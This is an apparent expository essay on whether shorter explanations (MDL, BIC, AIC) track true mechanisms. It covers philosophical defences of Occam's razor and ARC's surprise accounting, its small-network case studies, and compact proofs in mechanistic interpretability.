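Grünwald warns against equating MDL with BIC, because BIC takes into account the number of parameters but not their role in the model. His example compares two models of how perceived brightness depends on light intensity, Fechner's *y* = *a* ln(*x* + *b*) and Stevens' *y* = *ax*^*b*, each with two parameters and a noise term. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens' model fitted better in 67% of them, although Fechner's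 had produced the data. The more recent "refined" MDL measures how many different data patterns a model can fit, so it penalizes Stevens' model more for its flexibility and chooses Fechner's if the two fit equally well. In this case, a preference for simplicity corrects a bias towards the false model.

### Finding the true model and predicting well

A selection rule is consistent if its probability of choosing the best model approaches 1 as the data grow. When the true model is among the candidates and isn't too complicated for the sample, the best model is normally the true one. BIC is consistent under these conditions and AIC is not. Adding a useless parameter still raises the log-likelihood a little by chance, and twice this gain follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which doesn't shrink as data accumulate. AIC's threshold for adding a parameter doesn't rise either,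 so AIC keeps including useless parameters at the same rate.

| Observations | Gain AIC requires | Gain BIC requires | Chance AIC accepts a useless parameter | Chance BIC accepts a useless parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 16% | 0.02% |

Short descriptions are connected to truth because, given enough data, a penalty that grows with the sample size removes parameters that played no part in generating the data. But a simulation by Ding and colleagues shows how much this depends on the amount of data. They generated series of 500 values and fitted autoregressive models, which predict each value from a fixed number of earlier ones, called the model's order. Efficiency in the table is the best candidate's avoidable prediction error divided by that of the selected model, so 1 is ideal.

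| What generated the data | Average order, AIC | Average order, BIC | Efficiency, AIC | Efficiency, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of order 3 | 3.95 | 3.01 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Model of order 10 | 6.99 | 4.02 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Process with no finite order | 9.34 | 5.39 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

BIC did almost perfectly with the order-3 model. In the second row, the candidates went up to order 15, so they also included the true model, but BIC on average chose a model less than half as long. With 500 observations, even someone who knew the true order would have predicted better with a shorter model, because estimating ten parameters from so little data adds more error than it removes. The true model predicted best only in the larger samples, of 2,000 and 3,000 observations.

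Ding and colleagues therefore distinguish between selecting a model to understand how the data arose and selecting one to make predictions. Understanding requires a choice that stays the same as the sample grows. A model that is just "the lucky winner among a few close competitors" can still be used for prediction, but it may be seriously misleading as an account of the process that produced the data.

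No rule serves both purposes perfectly. Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that any consistent rule for estimating a regression function has a worst-case error that shrinks more slowly than the best possible rate, which statisticians call the minimax rate. Bayesian model averaging, which combines models instead of selecting one, doesn't achieve this rate either, but AIC does.

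To see where the conflict comes from, suppose we measure an effect of unknown size θ with *n* observations, each with noise of variance 1. Estimating θ gives an expected squared error of 1/*n*, and setting it to zero gives an error of θ². BIC sets it to zero if the estimate is smaller than √(ln *n*/*n*). If the true effect is half that size, BIC usually drops it, and the resulting error is (ln *n*)/4 times the error from estimating it. This ratio is 1.7 for a thousand observations and 3.5 for a million, and it grows without limit. Every consistent rule has this problem, because excluding useless parameters requires a threshold that keeps growing relative to the standard error, and that threshold also excludes real but weak effects.

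Later work narrowed the conflict without removing it. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) traces it to a particular set of parameter values and shows that the two goals are compatible without them. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij proposed the "switch distribution", which can change models as data arrive, and *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) reports that it achieves both goals in some cases. *Minimax rates without the fixed sample size assumption* (2020) changes the standard so that the worst case also covers the choice of sample size. The best achievable rate then slows slightly to (log log *n*)/*n*, and the switch distribution reaches it while remaining consistent, at least in the setting where this has been proved. The conflict persists under the original standard, and *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves that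 it also arises when choosing the number of components in a mixture of distributions.

For mechanistic explanations, this result means a selection rule that reliably keeps out useless parts also leaves out some real parts whose effects are weak. With more data, the parts it misses have weaker effects, but the rule is never guaranteed to find every real part.

### What the originators of MDL claim

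MDL's originators did not argue that simple models are more likely to be true. That argument starts from the premise that some distribution actually generated the data, which Rissanen called a "false assumption" that "we never want to make" in a 1989 passage quoted by Grünwald. He wanted to learn useful properties of the data. For him, a model was a language for describing regularities, and noise was whatever that language left undescribed. Data that look noisy under one model might still be compressed by another.

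Grünwald calls MDL's preference for simple models a strategy, "not a statement about how the world works", in reply to critics who accused MDL of a naive belief that simple models are more likely to be true. A strategy can be clever or stupid, but not true or false. In his example, someone fits polynomials to data that follow an exponential curve plus noise, so no polynomial is correct. With few observations, MDL chooses a low degree to avoid fitting the noise. As the sample grows, the chosen degree rises, and with high probability the polynomials converge on the exponential curve. Preferring simple models was sensible throughout, although the truth was more complex than any of them.

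Grünwald still wants MDL to be consistent, but as a sanity check. He would not trust a method in harder cases if it couldn't find the truth even when the truth was among the candidate models. *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity* concludes, more pessimistically, that nobody can ascertain the truth about models from a sample, and that we can only hope to model as well as possible.

A code length corresponds mathematically to a prior probability, but Grünwald treats the priors in MDL as tools for producing short codes, not as degrees of belief. In his view, then, a shorter code need not mean that a hypothesis is more likely to be true. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) goes further and replaces priors with more general "luckiness functions", which favour some hypotheses in the hope that the data will suit them, without requiring the analyst to believe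 that they will. So researchers who prefer the shortest explanation of a network because they think it is more likely to be true need an argument that MDL's founders did not supply.

### When none of the candidates is true

A set of candidates is misspecified if it doesn't contain the process that generated the data. MDL generally works well when a candidate is true but sometimes fails when the set is misspecified. Grünwald calls this "a bit ironic", since MDL doesn't assume that any candidate is true.

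Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved how badly compression can fail as a criterion in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2007). The task is to predict a yes-or-no label from an infinite list of yes-or-no features. Each candidate rule copies its answer from one feature. On easy examples, every feature gives the right answer. On hard ones, one feature is better than chance and the rest are random. The probability model that turns each rule into a code wrongly assumes that the rule is equally likely to err on every example.

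Suppose there are 1,000 examples and half are hard. The good feature is right on 60% of the hard examples, so it is wrong on 20% of all examples. Correcting its errors takes about 722 bits, since the code assumes they could fall on any example. But one of the endless coin-toss features happens to match all 500 hard examples. Finding it means searching through roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ features, so stating its position takes a little over 500 bits. It leaves no errors to correct, so MDL selects it. On new examples, it does no better than any other coin-toss feature and is wrong 25% of the time.

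A code that allowed for easy and hard examples would have chosen correctly, because it would need to locate the good feature's errors only among the hard examples, and correcting them would take about 486 bits. The wrong choice comes from the false assumption about errors, and more examples don't help, because all these lengths grow in proportion. Grünwald and Langford proved that the error of MDL, and of the corresponding Bayesian methods, can stay above the best rule's by a fixed margin however large the sample gets, even though the best rule is on the list and has a short code.

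The problem can also arise without an endless list of features. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated ordinary linear regression. The standard model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, but in their data about half the points lay exactly on the true line and the others were noisy. Over a range of sample sizes, adding data moved the Bayesian method to worse models with more and more parameters.

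Grünwald and van Ommen attribute this to "hypercompression", in which a mixture of bad models compresses the data better than any single good one. For example, suppose one model of a fair coin predicts 10% heads and another predicts 90%. Each needs an average of 1.74 bits per toss. Averaging their predictions gives 50% heads, which needs only one bit. The average compresses as well as possible, though both models are far from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight in the Bayesian calculation, by an amount they learn from the data.

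These are constructed examples, and wrong models often work well in practice. Grünwald mentions simple spam filters and speech recognisers that rely on assumptions known to be false. But the constructed examples show that the shortest explanation may not even be the best approximation among those considered, especially if it is nearly perfect on some inputs and poor on others.

### Defences of Occam's razor

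Philosophers have tried to say what simplicity is good for without assuming that the world is simple. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, base their answer on AIC. The best-fitting member of a family owes part of its fit to accidents in the sample, so its fit overstates how well it will predict new data. Akaike's theorem estimates the overstatement. Under certain conditions, an unbiased estimate of the family's predictive accuracy is

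ℓ − *k*,

which is AIC divided by −2. Simplicity matters because the number of parameters indicates how much of the fit to discount.

Forster and Sober's argument is about accuracy, and they explain why it would be hard to make the same argument about probability. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so the hypothesis "the curve is a line" can never be more probable than "the curve is a parabola or a line". We could compare lines with parabolas that bend, but then the preference for lines has to come from the prior probabilities we choose. Forster and Sober's defence also assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, and it matters less as data accumulate, because ℓ grows with the sample and *k* doesn't.

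Kevin Kelly does connect simplicity to truth, but he argues that preferring simple answers can spare an inquirer changes of mind on the way to the truth. *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007) considers problems in which complexity takes the form of effects that may appear at any time, such as new particles or new terms in an equation. Suppose an investigator has seen two effects and must say how many there are in total. Following Occam's razor, she answers two and changes her answer only when a third appears. A colleague guesses three before a third has appeared. He may then see no further effects until he goes back to two, as he eventually must if he is to be right in the case where there are only two. If a third effect then appears, he has to return to three, and he has changed his mind twice while she has changed hers once.

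Kelly proves that, in problems of this kind, always choosing the simplest answer compatible with the evidence minimises the worst-case number of retractions on the way to the truth. This doesn't make the current answer probable. The investigator who says "two" may be wrong, and she can't learn from the argument how long she must wait before trusting her answer.

Tom Sterkenburg examines a defence from machine learning in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. Learning theory can bound the gap between a rule's error on the examples a learner has seen and its error on new ones. In a version that uses description lengths, the learner fixes a code for all the rules before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule *h* in the code satisfies

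error on new examples ≤ error on seen examples + √((L(*h*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

where L(*h*) is the number of bits the code uses for *h*. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.06 for a rule of 100 bits and 0.19 for a rule of 1,000 bits. A short rule that does well on the examples is therefore safer to rely on than a long one that does equally well.

The inequality holds for any code fixed in advance, even one that gives short names to bizarre rules and long names to natural ones. It works because few rules can have short names, so there is little chance that one of them fits the data by luck. Sterkenburg concludes that learning theory justifies preferring a simpler class of hypotheses as a means to reliable learning, but only relative to the chosen class. If the class contains no good rule, the guarantee implies that the best rule found will continue to perform badly.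 Learners need prior knowledge to avoid choosing too simple a class, and the theory doesn't supply that knowledge.

These defences give three different reasons to prefer simplicity: better predictions, fewer reversals and fewer lucky fits. None of them shows that the shorter of two explanations is more likely to describe the mechanism.

### Compression and causes

The best argument that compression can find mechanisms comes from research on causes. Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf (2010), in *Causal Inference Using the Algorithmic Markov Condition*, start from the idea that similarities between objects need causal explanations. If two long texts share an unusual paragraph, one probably copied the other or both copied a third. Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that prints an object, turns this into a measurement. The information that *x* and *y* share is

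I(*x* : *y*) = K(*x*) + K(*y*) − K(*x*, *y*),

the number of bits saved by describing them together. The algorithmic Markov condition extends this to a whole diagram of causes. If the arrows in the diagram are correct, then, up to a constant,

K(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = K(*x*₁ given its direct causes) + … + K(*x*ₙ given its direct causes).

Given the shortest description of each object's direct causes, describing the objects one at a time takes about as little space as describing them together. If someone finds a much shorter joint description, the causal diagram must be missing a connection.

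Janzing and Schölkopf then apply the condition to mechanisms. For example, altitude affects temperature. The distribution of altitudes among a country's towns depends on where people settled, while the way temperature falls with altitude depends on physics. Knowing one tells us nothing about the other, so the shortest description of the data consists of two separate parts, P(altitude) and P(temperature given altitude). The reverse description starts with the distribution of temperatures and adds a rule for guessing a town's altitude from its temperature. This rule depends on where the towns are as well as on physics, so the two parts typically overlap, and describing them separately takes extra bits. Up to a constant, the description in the causal direction is never longer than the reverse one.

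The argument assumes the independence of mechanisms, meaning that the cause and the process that turns it into the effect are not adjusted to each other. If this holds, a shorter description is evidence about causes and not just a convenience. If the mechanism has been adjusted to its input, as an eye has evolved to suit daylight, the two share information, and the shorter description may be the one that wrongly goes from effect to cause. In practice, the answer may also depend on which computable code stands in for K.

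Data from several environments make the advantage larger. With towns from ten countries, the causal description needs ten distributions of altitude but only one copy of the physics, eleven parts in all. The reverse description needs ten distributions of temperature and ten rules for guessing altitude, or twenty parts. Liang Wendong, Simon Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) develop this idea in *Algorithmic Causal Structure Emerging Through Compression*. They study cases in which the usual assumptions don't identify a single causal model and there is no record of which variables changed between environments. Causal structure can then emerge from minimising an upper bound on the description length of all the data together. They propose this as an alternative definition of causality for such cases, so a compressed model that satisfies it is causal partly by definition. They also hypothesise that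 something similar might explain how causal knowledge arises in large language models.

### Applying the arguments to networks

Much of the statistical case for simplicity concerns small, noisy samples. But a researcher studying a network can run as many inputs as the budget allows, and the network gives the same output each time it is run on the same input. Suppose adding a one-parameter part to an explanation improves the log-likelihood by only 0.001 per input. Over 1,000 inputs the gain is 1, below the 3.5 that BIC requires, so BIC rejects the part. Over 10,000 inputs the gain is 10, above the required 4.6, so BIC accepts it. With enough inputs, even tiny systematic errors become worth correcting. The network's own weights are also a candidate explanation. They take a fixed number of bits to describe and leave no errors, so with enough inputs they give a shorter total description than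 any approximation whose corrections keep growing.

Consistency therefore holds but does not help. Given unlimited inputs, MDL would find a true description of the network's behaviour, but it could be as long as the network. Researchers who want something shorter have to accept some error, as Gauderis and colleagues do by fixing how much they will tolerate. Every explanation that uses this tolerance is an approximation, so the candidates are misspecified, and MDL's guarantees are weakest for misspecified models. Circuit explanations also resemble the constructed cases in which MDL fails. An explanation may be exactly right on ordinary prompts and often wrong on unusual ones, and a single average error treats its mistakes as if they were spread evenly. Measuring errors separately for different kinds of input removes that particular false assumption.

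Overfitting is still possible even though the network has no noise, because someone who searches through thousands of possible circuits on a few dozen prompts may find one that matches by luck. The inequality from learning theory gives a good reason to prefer a short explanation in this case, provided the researcher fixed the code before the search. But it bounds only the error that the researcher measured, and only on new prompts from the same source. If the researcher measured error in the outputs, a low bound doesn't show that the explanation has the internal steps right.

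Kelly's argument fits the way many researchers work. They begin with a small circuit and add a component when an experiment shows that the circuit needs it, which should spare them unnecessary reversals. But a part of the network that responds only to a rare input is like an effect that hasn't appeared yet, and researchers don't know how many such parts remain.

The independence of mechanisms is harder to justify. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the same error, so later layers adapt to what earlier ones produce. Their weights may well share information, and splitting them into short, independent parts may not match how the network actually divides its computation. The order of the layers already fixes the direction of causation, so compression isn't needed to find it, but which units to group together is still an open question.

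Using several environments is more promising for that question, because researchers can create environments by intervening. In the toy network, the counting rule was shorter than the paired comparisons. Suppose we overwrite the first two units with the values they have when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, then run all sixteen inputs again. The paired-comparison explanation needs one change, which is to always count the first pair as different. The counting rule is now wrong on all eight inputs in which x₁ and x₂ match, and listing those eight takes about 14 bits. A more systematic correction would check whether x₁ equals x₂, but that check is already half of the explanation the counting rule was supposed to replace. Overwriting the other pair would require the other half. So when a code has to cover interventions as well as ordinary runs, the counting rule loses the advantage it had when only the outputs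 mattered.

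## Summarising a network's behaviour versus explaining the network

Interventions removed the counting rule's advantage because the code then had to describe the toy network and not just its outputs. Surprise accounting builds this requirement into the score by counting the coincidences someone has to notice inside a particular network before the network's behaviour stops being surprising. The method comes from *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check AI systems by examining their internals.

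### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight binary inputs. Each of its two halves uses seven AND or OR gates to reduce the same eight inputs to a single value, and a final OR gate combines the two values. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

An explanation of this behaviour gets a score in bits:

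total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts about the circuit that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work, with one bit for each fact that had an even chance of being otherwise. The second term measures how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who knows those facts. If that person gives TRUE a probability of *p* on each input, 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. Without any explanation, *p* is 1/2, so the total is 256 bits.

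The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, so *p* rises to 3/4 and the total falls to 1 + 256 log₂(4/3), or about 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire that enters a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter the circuit, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate, so the two halves start with opposite values. In every later pair, either both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. Someone who doesn't yet know which gates are ANDs and which are ORs should expect the opposition between the halves to fall by about half at each layer, because it remains if the two matching gates differ in type and disappears if they are the same. The correlation between the halves therefore goes from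 −1 to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125 at the last gate. The chance that both inputs to the last gate are FALSE drops from 0.25 to 0.21875, and *p* rises to 0.78125. This pattern covers 15 pairs of wires, so it adds 15 bits to the explanation, and the total is 16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this takes another seven bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (*p* AND *q*) is the same as (NOT *p*) OR (NOT *q*), so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the last gate always outputs TRUE.

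| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although it makes up most of the final explanation. A researcher who kept only the discoveries that clearly shortened the explanation would probably discard the pattern, and would then never reach 23 bits.

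### The shortest account of the outputs

Surprise accounting looks like the two-part code, and ARC compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion. But ordinary MDL gives a very different answer if the data are the circuit's 256 outputs. The best circuit under MDL would ignore its inputs and output TRUE or, if it had to contain gates, be something like *x*₁ OR (NOT *x*₁). Both need no corrections and are far smaller than the original, which has fifteen AND and OR gates as well as its NOT gates. They summarise the outputs perfectly but don't describe how the original circuit produces them.

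MDL selects a model for a dataset, so it can replace the circuit with any model that has the same outputs. Surprise accounting keeps the circuit fixed and measures how well someone's knowledge of its gates accounts for what it does. "It always outputs TRUE" is then the fact that needs explaining. Someone could still offer it as an explanation after running all 256 inputs, but each check had an even chance of coming out FALSE. The explanation would therefore take 256 bits and leave no surprise, which is the same total as having no explanation.

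The two accounts also differ in whether they let us predict the effect of changing a gate. One of the two gates that feed the last OR is also an OR. If we replace it with an AND, the circuit outputs FALSE on some inputs. Anyone who knows about the mirrored halves can work this out. The circuit *x*₁ OR (NOT *x*₁) has no corresponding gate, so we can't use it to predict the effect of the change.

We can still find the mirrored halves by compressing the circuit's design instead of its outputs. Listing the type of each of the 15 gates and whether each of the 30 wires has a NOT takes 45 bits. Someone who knows that the halves mirror each other needs only 22 bits: 21 for the top half and one for the pair of wires into the last gate. This saves 23 bits, which equals the surprise of the full explanation.

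### When an explanation is complete

ARC's method also includes a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. It compares an explanation's total surprise with the bits of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, a measure of how strongly the designer or training process had to select for it. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better one.

We can count the bits of optimisation in the circuit. ARC chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. Given the top half, this construction fixed 23 binary choices: the types of seven gates, the NOTs on 15 pairs of wires, and the type of the last gate. The explanation also totals 23 bits, so it is complete unless the construction contained some accidental redundancy.

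A total well above the bits of optimisation suggests that the researcher has missed some structure. A total well below them should also raise doubts. A 10-bit explanation of the circuit, for example, would imply that about one random circuit in a thousand behaves this way for the same reason, which is hard to reconcile with 23 forced choices. The researcher would have to find redundancy in the construction or a mistake in the count. The amount of optimisation that produced the network therefore sets a floor for the total in surprise accounting. MDL has no comparable floor because it only compares the candidate explanations with each other.

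The rule can also make a long, inelegant explanation acceptable. When a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the best available account of what it does. ARC accepts the table if no explanation based on how the network generalises has a lower total. Similarly, if a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input until the output looks random, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the outputs as random.

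### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Trained networks are a harder test than a circuit built to have an explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC treats an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one deduced from the weights rather than from a sample of runs.

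ARC's simplest case study is a network that reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and reports the position of the smaller one. It has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Because it contains only weighted sums and units that replace negative values with zero, the difference between its two outputs always has the form

*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. The answer is right if this expression has the same sign as *x*₀ − *x*₁. In four of the regions it is enough for the correct coefficient to be the larger one. The other two contain the line where the numbers are equal, so there the coefficients have to be almost identical, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The small remaining mismatch predicts an error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000, which is very close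 to what ARC measured.

The surprise in this explanation comes from three kinds of check:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Steps that would be valid for any weights add no bits, and the calculation leaves almost no surprise about the accuracy. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, since making the coefficients nearly equal probably took some optimisation during training. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

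The analysis also let ARC write a better network by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Its two hidden units end up with max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₀) and max(0, *x*₀ − *x*₁), and its answer is always right. "The network subtracts one number from the other" is a shorter account than ARC's, but it is exactly true only of the handwritten network and doesn't predict the trained network's mistakes. More than half of the 40 bits account for how closely the trained weights approximate a subtraction.

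Checking every region stops being a good explanation in deeper networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise in the checks soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights, which is an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. For a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, but it is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

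The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. By normal standards, ARC made good progress on understanding it. One of the 16 hidden units approximately stores the largest number read before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one of the numbers left out. ARC used these ideas to write a network by hand that is 99% accurate.

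But the handwritten network has 22 hidden units, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to them. Most of the other 11 units are densely connected, and the small errors in the descriptions add up. ARC doesn't consider the network explained, because it couldn't turn these findings into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. The handwritten network is a readable solution to the same task, and it might have passed as the mechanism under a less demanding test.

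### The choice of reference class

To decide how surprising a fact about a circuit is, we need a reference class, meaning the circuits that the circuit could have been and the probability of each. In the Boolean example, each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire had a 50% chance of having a NOT. These are natural choices, but they affect the result.

Suppose that circuits of this kind normally have NOT gates on 30% of their wires instead of half. The chance that exactly one wire in a pair has a NOT is then 42%, so each of the eight differing pairs takes 1.25 bits to encode, and each of the seven matching pairs takes 0.79. The explanation that uses only the last gate stays at 107.25 bits, while the one that adds the NOT gates rises from 107.17 to 107.69, so it is now the longer of the two. The full explanation rises only to 23.5 bits and is still much shorter than both.

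A reference class plays the same role here as a language does in description length, and it creates the same problem. For trained networks, it is unclear which class to use. The class could be networks with random weights or the networks that the same training procedure tends to produce, and some explanations might need to combine several classes. Surprise accounting remains partly informal because no general rule exists for choosing among them.

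The example's count also leaves out the decision to compare matching wires. A strict count would have to include the search through other ways to pair them.

The bits of optimisation are uncertain too. ARC could count them for a circuit it had built, but nobody has measured them directly for a trained network. Ten parameters stored at 32 bits each give an upper limit of 320 bits, eight times the total that ARC found. The judgement that 40 bits is enough is based on an argument about what training probably had to do.

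### Compact proofs

A formal proof offers a stricter standard because it has to hold whatever the reference class. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, simple versions of the architecture behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that a network has at least a minimum accuracy, and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

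The two extreme ways to prove something about the network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. The trivial one is to state that accuracy is at least 0%, which needs no computation. The brute-force one is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, which gives the exact accuracy. Proofs between these extremes use knowledge of the mechanism to avoid some of that computation.

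The network has a single attention head, a component that sets how much the network draws on each position in the input. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies whatever gets the most attention. Because attending and copying are separate, Gross and colleagues could show that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. They call the resulting proof "cubic". Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs replace more of the remaining calculation with worst-case limits.

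| Proof | Operations to check | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | almost none | 0% |
| Sub-cubic, without an adjustment for shared variables | about 2 million | 35% |
| Sub-cubic, with the adjustment | about 2 million | 70% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95% |
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |

The cubic proof guarantees about five percentage points less accuracy than brute force, but checking it takes about four million times less compute. Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully if a proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Brute force leaves about a billion, which is 64 output values for each input, while the cubic proof leaves about 16,000. The shorter proofs generally left fewer, which suggests that they use more understanding of the network.

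The adjustment in the table shows how understanding can improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of *f* + *g*, where *f* is 10*y*, *g* is −10*y*, and *y* is 0 or 1. The sum is always 0, but minimising the two parts separately gives −10, because it allows *y* to be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. A researcher who knows that *g* depends mostly on *y* can move that dependence into the first part before minimising, which removes this error. In the transformers, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy with a proof of about the same length.

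These proofs remain valid even if the interpretation behind them is false, because Gross and colleagues prove that each calculation gives a lower limit on accuracy for any weights the network might have. In effect, a proof ablates the unexplained parts of the network by giving them the most damaging values possible, so whatever an interpretation misses lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tested whether better interpretations give tighter guarantees when proofs are the same length. Some of their proofs assume that the attention a number receives depends only on its size, not on which number comes last in the sequence. This approximation was close in all the networks, but the guarantees were tighter in those where it was closer, even among proofs of the same kind. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the closeness of the approximation accounted for about 41% of the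 variation in the guarantees across networks. This is evidence that a tight guarantee can indicate a faithful interpretation, provided we compare proofs of similar length.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also found that the most compact proofs are less faithful to the network's internals. To get a very short proof, the paper replaces the attention scores with a version that depends only on size, dropping parts that are small but not zero. Choosing the shortest proof would favour this kind of simplification and, in the limit, would select the trivial proof. Choosing the tightest guarantee would select brute force, which contains no account of the mechanism. Slides for the paper present it as a puzzle that more structure doesn't always give a better bound, and include a proposal to use proofs to compare interpretations of networks trained on group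 operations.

Much of the answer is that worst-case errors multiply. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simple approximation. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately must allow for all the small errors combining in the worst possible way. In the slides' example, the combined error is actually about 1.8, but the method that needs the least computation can only show that it is at most about 97. With a bound that large, the proof guarantees almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't accumulate.

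### Estimates without guarantees

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but doesn't think proofs will be feasible for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. ARC's example is an image model in which one unit detects curves and passes the result to a later unit that also detects curves. The weights between them seem to explain the later unit, but to prove anything about it, someone would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume there isn't one unless they find one.

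Mathematicians have the same difficulty proving that a pattern is absent. Nobody has proved that one tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though it would be surprising if they weren't. ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best guess by assuming that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. New evidence can overturn such a guess but not a proof.

Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but it estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are. However, an undiscovered connection can make the estimate wrong, whereas it would only loosen a proof's guarantee.

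ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a standard for these estimates. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. With *N* inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that, for any network, someone with a suitable explanation could estimate the average at least as accurately with the same amount of computation, without relying on a sample.

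ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could consist of the right answer and nothing else. An explanation that only gives the average output is as uninformative as "always TRUE" was for the circuit. ARC closed the loophole by splitting the input into two parts, *c* and *x*. The estimator has to find the average output over all *x* for a randomly chosen *c*, so it has to answer many different questions with one explanation. Write θ for the weights, π for the explanation, *M* for the network and *G* for the estimator. If *G* can use as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, the requirement is

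E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(*M*(*c*, *x*))].

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from sampling. The explanation's size can be at most a fixed multiple of the size of the weights, so it cannot list the answer for every *c* when there are too many.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC hasn't formally defined. Informally, it shouldn't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tested, out of a million. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 0.0001, because it has data on only a hundred inputs and no reason to expect the rest to be similar. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator can't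 give 1 until it has that explanation.

ARC doesn't require people to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. It judges an explanation by how accurately an algorithm can use it to answer questions about the network. This removes one reason to prefer short explanations, that they are easier for people to use.

### Progress on random and trained networks in 2026

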